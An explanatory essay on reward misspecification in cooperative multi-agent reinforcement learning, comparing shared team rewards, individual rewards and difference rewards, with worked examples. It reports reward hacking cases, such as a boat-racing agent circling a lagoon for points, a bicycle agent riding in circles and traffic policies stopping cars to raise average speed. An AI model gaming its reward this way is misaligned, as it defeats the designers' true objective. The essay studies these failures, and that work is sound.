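# Reward misspecification in cooperative multi-agent learning: shared team rewards and individual rewards

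## Shared, individual and mixed rewards, and the claim about them

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Multi-agent reinforcement learning applies this method to several programs that act in the same environment, such as the controllers of a city's traffic signals or language models that write software together. When the programs share a goal, the designer can give them all a single score based on the team's result, give each its own score, or blend the two.

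The goal, or true objective, is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has expressed it as a formula. The programs learn only from the score that a formula gives them. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between that formula and the goal. It can lead to reward hacking, in which the programs score highly but fail to achieve the goal. A common argument holds that a single score for the whole team makes a mismatch less likely, because the designer states the goal only once, and dividing it among the members would add chances for error.

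### Agents, policies, rewards and returns

An agent is the program that learns. At each step it observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, usually a probability for each available action. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards from a given step onwards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

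An action can bring no immediate reward and still have a positive return, because the return includes later rewards. For example, if a soccer robot's only reward is 1 point for a goal in the last minute, it receives no reward until then, but its early passes still have a positive return.

### Several agents with partial views

Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, uses "cooperative" only for learning in which all agents share a single reward. The standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), in which each agent chooses its own actions ("decentralised") without seeing the whole situation ("partially observable").

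An everyday case has the same structure. Two flatmates shop for one dinner in a large supermarket. They split up to save time, and their phones have no signal.

| Component | What it is | In the supermarket |
|---|---|---|
| I | The set of agents | The two flatmates |
| S | The possible states of the world, with probabilities for the starting state | What is on the shelves and in each basket, and where each flatmate stands |
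| Aᵢ | The actions open to agent i; one action from each agent makes a joint action **a** | Walk to an aisle, take an item, go to the till |
| T | The probability that state s turns into state s′ after a joint action | An item goes from shelf to basket, unless another customer takes it first |
| R | The reward R(s, **a**), one number for the whole team | At the till, a point for each ingredient on the list, minus a point for each duplicate |
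| Oᵢ | The observations that agent i can receive | The aisle in front of that flatmate |
| O | The probability of each joint observation, given the joint action and the new state | A crowd sometimes hides a shelf |
| H | The horizon, or number of steps | The minutes until closing time |
| γ | The discount factor | How much less a point counts when it comes late |

Because the flatmates never see the full state, it helps them to remember what they have done and seen. A local policy therefore maps an agent's whole history of actions and observations to its next action. The flatmate in the dairy aisle has to decide about the butter using what she has seen and a guess at what the other is doing. A solution to the Dec-POMDP is a joint policy, which consists of one local policy per agent. The best joint policy has the highest expected return from the start.

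Finding an optimal joint policy is very hard. Amato calculates that an agent with |A| actions and |O| observations has |A| to the power (|O|^H − 1)/(|O| − 1) deterministic policies over H steps. With two actions and two observations, that makes 128 policies over three steps and about two billion over five. A pair of such agents has roughly 4.6 × 10¹⁸ joint policies over five steps. Solving a Dec-POMDP exactly takes essentially doubly exponential time in the worst case, whereas a single decision-maker who sees the full state needs only polynomial time. Practical methods search by trial and error instead, so how much an agent can learn from each reward matters a good deal.

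### The three arrangements

The Dec-POMDP has one reward function. The stochastic game, a more general model, allows a separate function Rᵢ for each agent i. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) defines the cooperative setting as the special case R₁ = … = Rₙ = R.

- A shared team reward gives every agent the same number, R(s, **a**). In robot soccer, each robot on the team gets +1 when the team scores and −1 when it concedes, the goalkeeper as much as the striker.
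- An individual reward gives agent i the number Rᵢ(s, **a**), from a function that the designer wrote for that agent. The striker gets a point for each goal it scores itself, and the goalkeeper gets one for each save.
- A mixed reward gives agent i the weighted combination w·R(s, **a**) + (1 − w)·Rᵢ(s, **a**), with w between 0 and 1. The striker gets most of its reward from the team's goals and a little from its own shots on target.

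Mixed rewards are useful because many cooperative problems require agents to learn tasks of their own while contributing to the group's success, as Sheikh and Bölöni (2020) point out in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Combined Individual and Team Reward*. In language-model training, combining several kinds of reward may even be the usual choice. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, tagged 84 publications and systems by reward type and found 15 with hybrid rewards, 10 with shared rewards and 4 with individual rewards. Zhang selected them by hand and warns against reading the counts as proportions of the whole field.

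Surveys also use "mixed" in a different sense, for games that combine common and conflicting interests, whatever formula produces the rewards. Some algorithms compute a separate learning signal for each agent from a shared team reward. This signal is per-agent credit, which differs from an individual reward because the designer has still written only one reward function.

### The claim and the contrary view

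Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) make an often-repeated version of the claim in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, a paper mainly about learning from a shared reward. It presents COMA, a method that estimates how much each agent contributed to the team's result. They acknowledge in the introduction that a designer can sometimes write a reward function for each agent, but argue that such rewards are not generally available in cooperative settings and "often fail to encourage individual agents ...". *F2A2* (2020), a paper on decentralised learning, repeats both reasons almost word for word, with "usually" in place of "often". Foerster and colleagues offer these reasons as motivation and do not test either one, because their experiments compare ways of learning from a shared reward.

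Failing to encourage sacrifice is a milder fault than discouraging it. A striker that earns points only for its own goals gets nothing for passing to a better-placed teammate. The designer can fix this by adding a point for each assist, but then has another term to get right, and the robots may start to pass when one of them should shoot. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, raise a related difficulty with reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning. They note that only a small class of such additions is sure to preserve the true objective.

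Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend the claim to teams of language models. They argue that individual rewards require complex designs for each agent and can set the agents against one another, and that researchers rarely explain the reasons for them. A joint reward, they write, lets the agents specialise "without complex prompt or reward engineering". But a joint reward can still need engineering, as one of their own experiments shows. Two models summarise the same Reddit post, one briefly and one in detail, and the joint reward is a weighted sum of three measures: the lengths of the two summaries and the ratio between them, the overlap in their vocabulary, and the number of transition words, which stands in for logical coherence. The designer wrote one function instead of two, but still had to choose proxies for good summaries,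 which Liu and colleagues call simple approximations. Three of the same researchers were more guarded about rewards in general in a later paper, *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). They write that reliable rewards are difficult to construct because complete and accurate metrics are often missing and hard to aggregate.

In robotics, Freed, Kapoor and colleagues (2021) instead defend individual rewards in *Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling*, for two reasons. First, individual rewards are relatively common in practice. For example, a delivery vehicle can naturally be scored by its delivery rate, and a soccer team can credit the player who scores. Second, individual rewards are more general. Any shared reward can be written as a set of equal individual rewards, but many sets of individual rewards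 cannot be replaced by a single shared function.

The generality of individual rewards is a weak argument that they lead to fewer errors, though, because a designer who can write ten identical reward functions can also write a great many combinations that make agents work against each other. Freed and colleagues warn that a poorly designed reward may make agents selfish or competitive. They do not assume that agents will cooperate well if each pursues its own reward, and their method instead trains every agent to maximise the sum of all the individual rewards. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar setup in which each agent has its own reward function and the shared goal is to maximise the average reward.

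A sum or an average is also a single number for the whole team, which narrows the disagreement considerably. Both Foerster and colleagues and Freed and colleagues think that agents with separate rewards may neglect the team. They disagree about whether usable individual scores are readily available, which surely depends on the task. A fleet's total deliveries are the sum of each vehicle's deliveries, so individual scores take almost no extra work to obtain. In soccer, several players usually contribute to a goal, so crediting only the last one to touch the ball is the designer's choice.

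### Three meanings of "easier"

The claim that a shared reward is easier can mean that it is easier to design, easier to specify accurately, or easier for agents to learn from. A reward scheme can do well on one of these and badly on another, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

How easy a reward is to write down depends on how many functions and terms the designer needs, how much knowledge of the task they require and how many rounds of revision they go through. The evidence is in published reward functions and engineers' accounts of designing them. A shared reward needs only one function where individual rewards might need ten, but it requires a measurable team outcome. Soccer has the score, but a pair of summaries has no comparable measure, so the designer has to build a substitute.

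A reward is right if agents that maximise it also achieve the true objective. Three kinds of evidence bear on this: theory that establishes conditions under which an agent that raises its own reward also raises the team's, reported failures, and experiments that measure the true objective separately from the reward. Traffic control shows why the separate measurement is needed. In *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teams*, Wang, Damani and colleagues (2022) describe traffic signals that each earn reward for a short queue at their own junction, while the city judges the system by average travel time. Shorter queues at individual junctions do not guarantee a shorter average travel time. A shared reward can also fail to match the true objective. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the difficulty to situations the designer did not foresee,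 where a sensible-looking formula becomes counterproductive, and notes that corrections are hard because the components of a reward compete in ways that are difficult to predict. That applies to any formula with several terms, whether one agent receives the reward or all of them do.

Simulated benchmarks can mislead on this point. When experimenters measure success by the team reward itself, the shared reward is correct by definition, so the comparison can show that an individual reward was wrong but not that the shared one was.

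Ease of learning is how quickly and how far agents improve with a given amount of training, judged by learning curves, final scores and how noisy the training signal is. Many researchers think individual rewards make learning easier. Du and colleagues agree, but warn that such rewards create many poor equilibria, meaning sets of policies that no agent can improve on for itself by changing only its own policy, although the team as a whole could do better. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observes that if a designer had the optimal reward for each agent, the problem would reduce to training several independent learners. Doubts about shared rewards predate deep learning. In a 1999 report, *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer studied 168 simulated agents and expected each to learn very little from a shared reward,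 since its own action barely changes the total.

More recent results cast some doubt on that expectation. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained organisations of up to nine language-model agents on one collective signal, without estimating any agent's contribution, and performance rose with training. They also cite earlier work in which agents trained on the team reward alone with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, matched methods designed to divide the credit.

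A trained team can therefore perform poorly for two different reasons. If the agents collect more and more of the written reward while the true objective stagnates or falls, the reward is wrong. If the written reward hardly rises, the agents have failed to learn from it, but it may still describe the goal accurately. An experiment has to report both the written reward and the true objective for readers to distinguish these cases.

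## Why goals stated in words are hard to write as rewards

People can agree on what "drive safely" or "play good soccer" means without being able to write it as a formula. To turn such a goal into a reward, the designer has to express it using things that a sensor or simulator can measure. The reward can fail to match the goal at this step, before any agent has learned anything.

### From a meaning to a number

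Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, divide the designer's work into two steps. The designer first identifies everything that matters and finds a measure for each item, then combines the measures into one number. Their list for driving includes progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside the car. In the second step, the designer must answer questions that drivers never have to answer exactly, such as how many minutes of delay are as bad as one dented bumper. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians would give different answers, and answers also vary by region. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a driving reward depends on the weather and the type of driving environment.

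Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe this gap using the linguistic distinction between syntax, the form of an expression, and semantics, its meaning. They treat the reward numbers as syntax, and the ranking of policies that results from adding up the rewards over time as their meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. If a designer doubles every reward in robot soccer, the ranking stays the same, and so does the goal. But a small change to a single term can put a different policy at the top, and the designer may not notice this by reading the formula.

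Some goals cannot be written as a Markov reward, the usual kind, which depends only on the current situation and not on the history. Abel and Ho recount a 2021 theorem that in any finite environment, there is some way of dividing the policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no Markov reward can reproduce.

For example, a designer might want a car to drive down two streets in turn and keep to the same side on both, whether left or right. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for keeping left and right on the first street, and L₂ and R₂ those on the second. The two acceptable policies earn L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂, and the two unacceptable ones earn L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. The acceptable pair and the unacceptable pair have the same total, so the acceptable policies cannot both score higher than both unacceptable ones. The designer can fix this by making the second reward depend on the side the car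 chose on the first street.

The same arithmetic applies to two cars that meet on one street. If each car's score depends only on its own side of the road, no choice of scores gives both matching outcomes (both cars keep left, or both keep right) a higher total than both mismatches. A shared reward can do so, and so can individual rewards that depend on both cars' choices.

The best-known failures have a more ordinary cause. "Finish the race first" is easy to express, but the designer used a different formula for the reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) explain in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that designers use a proxy, which is easier to measure or optimise than the true objective.

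### How a proxy departs from the goal

A proxy can leave something out. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a robot whose designer, Alice, bases its reward on a program that recognises types of terrain, but never considers lava. When the robot meets lava, the program classifies it meaninglessly, the reward for crossing becomes arbitrary, and the robot may drive to its destruction. Pan and colleagues also cite a 2020 hide-and-seek experiment with three to six agents, in which the designers did not at first penalise leaving the play area, and the hiders learned to run away from the seekers endlessly.

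A proxy can also weight the right quantities wrongly, for example by counting the same outcome twice. Knox and colleagues describe a driving reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs, both of which cover damage to the car. Mixing team and individual rewards can cause the same error. If a striker earns one point when the team scores and another when it scores itself, a goal it scores is worth twice as much to it as a teammate's goal. The designer may want this weighting, but should choose it deliberately.

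Finally, an agent may earn the proxy reward in a way the designer did not think of. Suppose a designer gives a soccer robot a point for every touch of the ball, because good teams usually have plenty of possession. The robot could stand over the ball and tap it for the whole match.

### The bicycle and the boat

In an early example, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it collected reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

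Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a bicycle that moves along a short row of positions. Each step loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A forward step now earns 2 points and a backward step still loses 1, so each forward-and-back pair earns 1 point. With no discounting and no time limit, the bicycle can collect more than 100 points without ever reaching the goal. If the designer also deducts 3 points for every backward step, each pair loses 2 points and the bicycle no longer gains by going back and forth. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives a general rule for such repairs, specifying additions to the reward that leave the best policy unchanged.

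*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent whose reward was its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

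The agent had clearly learned well from the reward it was given. DeepMind (2020) attributes such behaviour to how the task was specified, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. Knox and colleagues go further and object to the term "reward hacking", because it blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed reward.

Both cases involved a single agent, but a designer who gave either reward to a whole team would pass the same error to every member.

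### A single measure for a whole road

Pan and colleagues' traffic experiments come closer to a team reward. In their simulation, cars on a ramp try to merge onto a highway. Most of the cars follow a model of human driving, and a learned policy controls the others' acceleration. The true objective is a short average commute with little acceleration. The proxy replaces commute time with average speed, which sounds equivalent.

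Small neural networks learned to merge while slowing the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the controlled cars on the ramp. The far more numerous cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose. Average commute time also rose, because the cars on the ramp were stuck. If nine cars on the highway speed up from 25 to 30 metres per second while a tenth drops from 25 to zero, the average speed rises from 25 to 27. The stopped car lowers the average speed by only 2.5 metres per second, but its commute time grows for as long as it stands still.

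Average speed measures the traffic as a whole, and no car had a separate reward, but using one goal for the entire system did not prevent the mismatch. A single policy controlled the cars, so the experiment does not show how separate learners would have behaved. But the best joint behaviour under a shared reward depends on the reward and on what the agents can see and do, and dividing the learning among them would not have corrected the reward formula.

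Pan and colleagues built nine such proxies in four simulated tasks and trained networks of very different sizes on them. They distinguish errors of weighting, ontology (a different measure of the same concept) and scope (the right measure over too small an area or too short a time).

| Task and true objective | Proxy | Kind of error | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
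| Traffic: short commutes, little acceleration | Penalty for acceleration too small | Weighting | No |
| | Penalty for lane changes too small | Weighting | Yes, suddenly |
| | Speed in place of commute time | Ontology | Yes, suddenly |
| | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID policy: balance economic, health and political costs | Health cost weighted too lightly | Weighting | No |
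| | Political cost ignored | Ontology | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid, an Atari game: score points while flying smoothly | Smooth movement weighted too lightly | Weighting | No |
| | Penalty for shooting added | Ontology | No |
| Insulin dosing: low expected cost of treatment | Health risk in place of cost | Ontology | Yes, gradually |

The scope error resembles rewarding each traffic signal individually for short queues, because in both cases an agent can improve the measurement in one place by moving the problem elsewhere.

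A "no" in the last column is less reassuring than it looks. With the Riverraid reward that underweighted smooth movement, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training did, after an initial period in which the proxy and true rewards rose together. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin, which made treatment more expensive overall at the prices the researchers used. They judged the result for a patient who needs to keep costs down, but the proxy would have been the right goal for a patient who cares only about health.

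Checking whether the proxy correlates with the true reward would have missed most of these problems. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation in four of their settings, early in training and again at the highest proxy reward. It was negative only for the speed proxy on the merging road. Agents exploited other proxies even though their correlation with the true reward was clearly positive.

### Published rewards for driving

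Unlike Pan and colleagues, who introduced errors on purpose, Knox and colleagues looked for errors in rewards that other researchers had published. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, including every one they could find at a leading robotics or machine-learning venue, and examined ten in detail, mostly with help from their authors.

One of their tests, which needs no training, compares a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Anyone would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the calculation, and seven of those gave the crash the higher score. This can happen when, for example, the points for covering half the distance outweigh the penalty for the collision.

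A second test measures how much risk a reward function accepts. It finds the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score:

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

Suppose that parking earns 0, a successful trip 100 and a crash −50. Then p, the success rate at which driving and parking have the same expected reward, is one third, so driving has the higher expected reward even when almost two trips in three end in a crash. At a success rate of one third, the car crashes twice for every successful trip, and since each crash comes halfway through a trip, it crashes once per trip-length driven. Knox and colleagues converted the nine published rewards into kilometres per crash in this way. None of them required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even under the strictest, driving would have had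 a higher expected reward than parking for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as such a driver. One of the nine came from a racing video game, to which real-world safety standards do not apply.

Designers set such lenient penalties to help the agent learn. An untrained agent crashes constantly, so with a realistic penalty it may learn that the safest policy is never to move, and then stop improving. A small penalty keeps it driving. Knox and colleagues accept that this is a problem, but they object to the small penalty because it changes the goal to suit an unskilled learner. They suggest starting with a good policy, or increasing the penalty to its true value as the agent improves.

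Thirteen of the 19 papers also rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, eight used such rewards, and none of the eight separated them from the true objective. Only three of those eight reported the return their agents earned. Without the return, readers cannot tell whether a car that crashed had failed to learn from its reward or had done what the reward encouraged.

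Knox and colleagues chose papers from prominent venues, and rewards used in industry may be better. But their results show that papers with these errors passed expert review, even in a field where good and bad outcomes are often easy to tell apart.

### How designers arrive at their formulas

The designers of eight of the driving rewards described their process to Knox and colleagues, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, looked at its behaviour and adjusted the terms until they were satisfied. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experienced practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their most recent reward function this way.

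They then watched 30 people design rewards. The participants came from four American research universities. Most were doctoral students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The designer chooses four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

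To test the submitted rewards separately from the learning, Booth and colleagues computed an approximately optimal policy for each reward and checked whether it did as well as the optimal policy for the true objective. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards passed. Only 47% passed when food and water were in opposite corners, so just over half of the participants had written a reward that did not express the task, even though the task had a single agent and they had only four numbers to choose.

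One participant, for example, gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty because it was the best state, and −1 to being both because it was the worst. Being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, and being thirsty but not hungry got −0.35. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks sensible. The agent earns a small positive reward there on most steps, whereas a long walk to the food exposes it to thirst, and it then loses a full point at each step on the way back. Most participants (83%) ranked the states in this way, by how good they seemed. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time, although the agent maximises that total.

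Nearly all of them (97%) added intermediate rewards, although the available algorithms could learn from the simplest correct reward, which was one point for each step without hunger. They may have expected learning to be difficult, or added the extra rewards out of habit.

Through trial and error, participants also fitted their rewards to particular algorithms. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents did on the true objective while learning from them. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A finding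 that one reward is easier to learn from than another may therefore hold only for the algorithm and settings used to test it.

The grid world is a single artificial task, and an hour is less time than most engineers would have. But Booth and colleagues gave participants the true objective as a formula, which was a great advantage. They acknowledge that such a measure is often hard to specify in practice.

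This difficulty remains when the search for a reward is automated. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, describe reward design as a bottleneck. In their system, a language model writes parts of reward functions and revises them after each round of training. They define the problem as finding the reward R for which F(π_R) is highest, where π_R is the policy that training on R produces and F is a "fitness function" that scores the policy's performance on the task. The search can find a reward from which agents learn well, but someone has to supply F. If F is only a proxy for what people want, the search will favour rewards that fit the proxy.

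### What the cases cannot settle

People write about the boat in the lagoon because it is striking. They rarely publish reports about rewards that worked as expected, so a collection of failures does not show how often failures occur. The counts above don't give a general rate either. Pan and colleagues found harm from five of nine proxies, but they had deliberately made all nine wrong. The figures for driving papers cover one research field, and those for the grid world cover one exercise.

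The cases also give little evidence about whether team rewards or individual rewards fail more often. If a designer gets one function right 47% of the time, as in the grid world, the chance of getting ten agents' functions all right is about 1 in 1,900, but only if the errors are independent and each function is as hard to write as the team's. Ten identical delivery vehicles can use copies of one function, which are all right or all wrong. A reward for one vehicle's deliveries may also be much simpler than a reward for the smooth running of a whole city's traffic, and a slight error in one agent's reward may not harm the team. To compare the two kinds of reward, researchers would need to have designers write both for the same team and then measure the true objective separately, which none of these studies did.

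## Theory: when individual rewards agree with the team's goal

A team of two is small enough to make this comparison by hand. Suppose two robots move parcels through a heavy door that swings shut by itself. In each round, each robot either carries parcels or holds the door open, without knowing what the other will do. If both carry, they lose time at the door and make one delivery each. If one carries and the other holds the door, the carrier makes three deliveries and the holder makes none. If both hold the door, neither makes a delivery. For now, the true objective is to maximize total deliveries.

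| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 1's deliveries | Robot 2's deliveries | Team's deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries | Carries | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Carries | Holds | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Holds | Carries | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Holds | Holds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the designer rewards each robot for its own deliveries. A robot that carries earns 1 if the other robot also carries and 3 if the other holds. A robot that holds earns 0 either way. Carrying always earns more, so both robots carry, and the team makes two deliveries when it could have made three.

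These individual rewards add up to the team's total in every row of the table, but a robot can still raise its own reward while lowering that total. When a robot leaves the door to carry parcels, it gains one delivery and its teammate loses two, and its own reward includes only the gain. Wolpert and Tumer describe the same problem with rush-hour traffic in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*. If each driver's reward is a quick journey and the goal is the sum of those rewards, any change that helps every driver also raises the sum, but a single driver can still gain by delaying the others.

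Under a shared reward, each robot's reward is the number of deliveries the team makes, so the designer does not have to work out what holding the door is worth. If the other robot carries, holding earns 3 and carrying earns 2. If the other robot holds, carrying earns 3 and holding earns nothing. When each robot settles on one action, the only equilibria are the two outcomes with one carrier and one holder, both worth 3.

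The example supports Foerster and colleagues' worry about sacrifice, because a robot that holds the door gives up a delivery of its own. But it shows only that one individual reward fails, and the designer can try to repair that reward.

### Paying a robot to hold the door

The simplest repair is to add b points to a robot's reward whenever it holds the door. If the other robot carries, holding now earns b and carrying earns 1, so the robot holds if b is above 1. If the other robot holds, carrying earns 3, so the robot carries if b is below 3. Any bonus between 1 and 3 therefore gives the same two equilibria as the shared reward.

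A bonus below 1 changes nothing. With a bonus above 3, each robot holds the door whatever the other does, so neither delivers anything. At b = 4, this earns them a combined 8 points per round, the highest total available.

The limits of 1 and 3 depend on the door. Suppose a lighter door lets two carriers make two deliveries each, for a team maximum of four. If the designer had chosen a bonus of 2.5, a robot whose partner carries would still earn more by holding the door than by carrying (2.5 against 2). One robot would therefore keep holding the door even though this is no longer necessary, and the team would make three deliveries. With the shared reward, both robots would learn to carry without the designer changing anything.

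The right bonus also depends on the other robot's reward. If only robot 1 gets a bonus, robot 2 always carries, and any bonus above 1, even 10 points, makes robot 1 hold the door. If the designer then gives robot 2 the same 10 points, deliveries stop. A designer therefore can't check an individual reward without knowing what the teammates receive.

Similar failures occur in larger simulations. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) warn that poorly specified extra rewards can lead agents to hoard resources or favour their own subtasks. In the game Overcooked-AI, where agents cook and deliver meals together, the result is blocked corridors and badly timed handovers.

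### Aligned individual rewards

The bonus works between 1 and 3 because it makes each robot rank its own actions as the team reward does. An individual reward with this property is aligned, or "factored" in Wolpert and Tumer's terminology. Write a₋ᵢ for the actions of all agents except agent i. The reward Rᵢ is aligned with the team reward R if, for every a₋ᵢ and any two actions x and y that agent i could take,

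Rᵢ(x, a₋ᵢ) > Rᵢ(y, a₋ᵢ) exactly when R(x, a₋ᵢ) > R(y, a₋ᵢ).

A reward for a robot's own deliveries fails this test when the other robot carries, because the robot earns more by carrying but the team earns more if it holds the door. The shared reward passes in any environment because Rᵢ and R are the same function, so the designer can be sure it passes without knowing anything about doors or teammates.

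Wolpert and Tumer prove that an individual reward is aligned exactly when it is an increasing function of the team reward. The function may differ for each combination of the other agents' actions, so the designer has many aligned rewards to choose from. If all the rewards are aligned and each agent settles on one action, the equilibria are the same as under the shared reward. At these equilibria, no agent can improve the team's result by changing its action alone, though two agents might improve it by changing together.

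A reward that depends only on a robot's own action would be the easiest to learn from, but it can't always be aligned with the team's goal. If a robot gets h points for holding and c points for carrying, alignment requires h to be larger than c when the other robot carries and smaller than c when the other robot holds. No fixed pair of numbers can do both. Wolpert and Tumer give a similar example in which the team's reward is the product of two agents' numbers, so raising one number helps or hurts depending on the sign of the other.

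A bonus that ranks a robot's actions correctly when the other robot's action is certain can rank them wrongly when agents act at random, as they do while exploring. Suppose the bonus is 2 and the other robot carries in 60% of rounds. Holding earns 2 points and carrying earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 on average, so the robot maximises its own reward by holding. The team, however, would average 2.4 deliveries if the robot carried and only 1.8 if it held. Only a bonus of 1.5 ranks the two actions correctly at every probability, because the robot's gain from carrying instead of holding is then always half the team's gain.

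### The difference reward

A designer can avoid searching for the right bonus by starting from the team reward and subtracting something that agent i's own action cannot change. The subtraction lowers the reward for all of the agent's actions equally, so it leaves their order alone. A natural amount to subtract is what the team would have earned without the agent, which leaves the agent's contribution:

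Dᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = R(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − R(a₋ᵢ)

This is the difference reward. Wolpert and Tumer called their version the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would have been like without him.

To compute it for the door, the designer needs to know what one robot achieves alone. Suppose a lone robot makes one delivery if it carries and none if it holds the door.

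| Other robot | This robot | Team reward | Team reward without this robot | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries | Carries | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Carries | Holds | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Holds | Carries | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Holds | Holds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With difference rewards, a robot gets 2 points for holding the door for a carrier and nothing for holding it when no one comes through. Holding earns more than carrying when the other robot carries, and carrying earns more when the other robot holds, which is what the team needs. When one robot carries and the other holds, their rewards add up to 5, although the team makes only three deliveries. Adding up to the team's total is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for individual rewards to work.

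The proof that the difference reward preserves each agent's ranking takes one line. Compare two actions x and y while the other agents' actions stay the same:

Dᵢ(x, a₋ᵢ) − Dᵢ(y, a₋ᵢ) = [R(x, a₋ᵢ) − R(a₋ᵢ)] − [R(y, a₋ᵢ) − R(a₋ᵢ)] = R(x, a₋ᵢ) − R(y, a₋ᵢ)

This is stronger than alignment, because the gap between the two actions has the same size, as well as the same sign, under the difference reward and the team reward. The two rewards therefore still agree after averaging over the other agents' random actions. If the other robot carries 60% of the time, the difference reward averages 1.8 for carrying and 1.2 for holding, while the team reward averages 2.4 and 1.8. The gap is 0.6 in both cases.

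The proof also holds if the designer is wrong about what a lone robot achieves. A designer who believed that a lone carrier makes five deliveries would subtract 5 instead of 1. The first two entries in the last column would become −3 and −2, and holding would still earn more. For the same reason, the designer can replace the agent's action with a fixed default, such as holding the door, instead of removing the agent, though the choice of default can affect how easily the agent learns.

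Tasks with many steps need more care, because an agent's action can change what its teammates do later. Suppose robot 1 holds the door all morning, so robot 2 fetches a bigger trolley for the afternoon. If the designer deletes robot 1 from the record of the day but leaves the bigger trolley in, the subtracted amount depends on what robot 1 did, and the proof no longer applies. Wolpert and Tumer solve this by resetting everything the agent's action influenced, which they call its effect set. The altered record doesn't have to be physically possible, so the designer doesn't need to simulate a day without robot 1, but does need to know what belongs in the effect set. Wolpert and Tumer often had to guess, including in their simulation of 168 agents choosing nights at a bar, and accepted rewards that were only approximately aligned.

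The difference reward weakens the argument that splitting a reward among agents adds chances for error, because the designer states the goal only once, in R, and a formula derives each agent's different reward from it. However, the method needs values of R for situations that never happened. A program can recalculate a delivery count with one robot removed, but if the team reward is a customer's rating at the end of the day, the customer can't rate a day that didn't take place. A learning algorithm such as COMA can try to estimate the missing value.

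### Potential-based shaping

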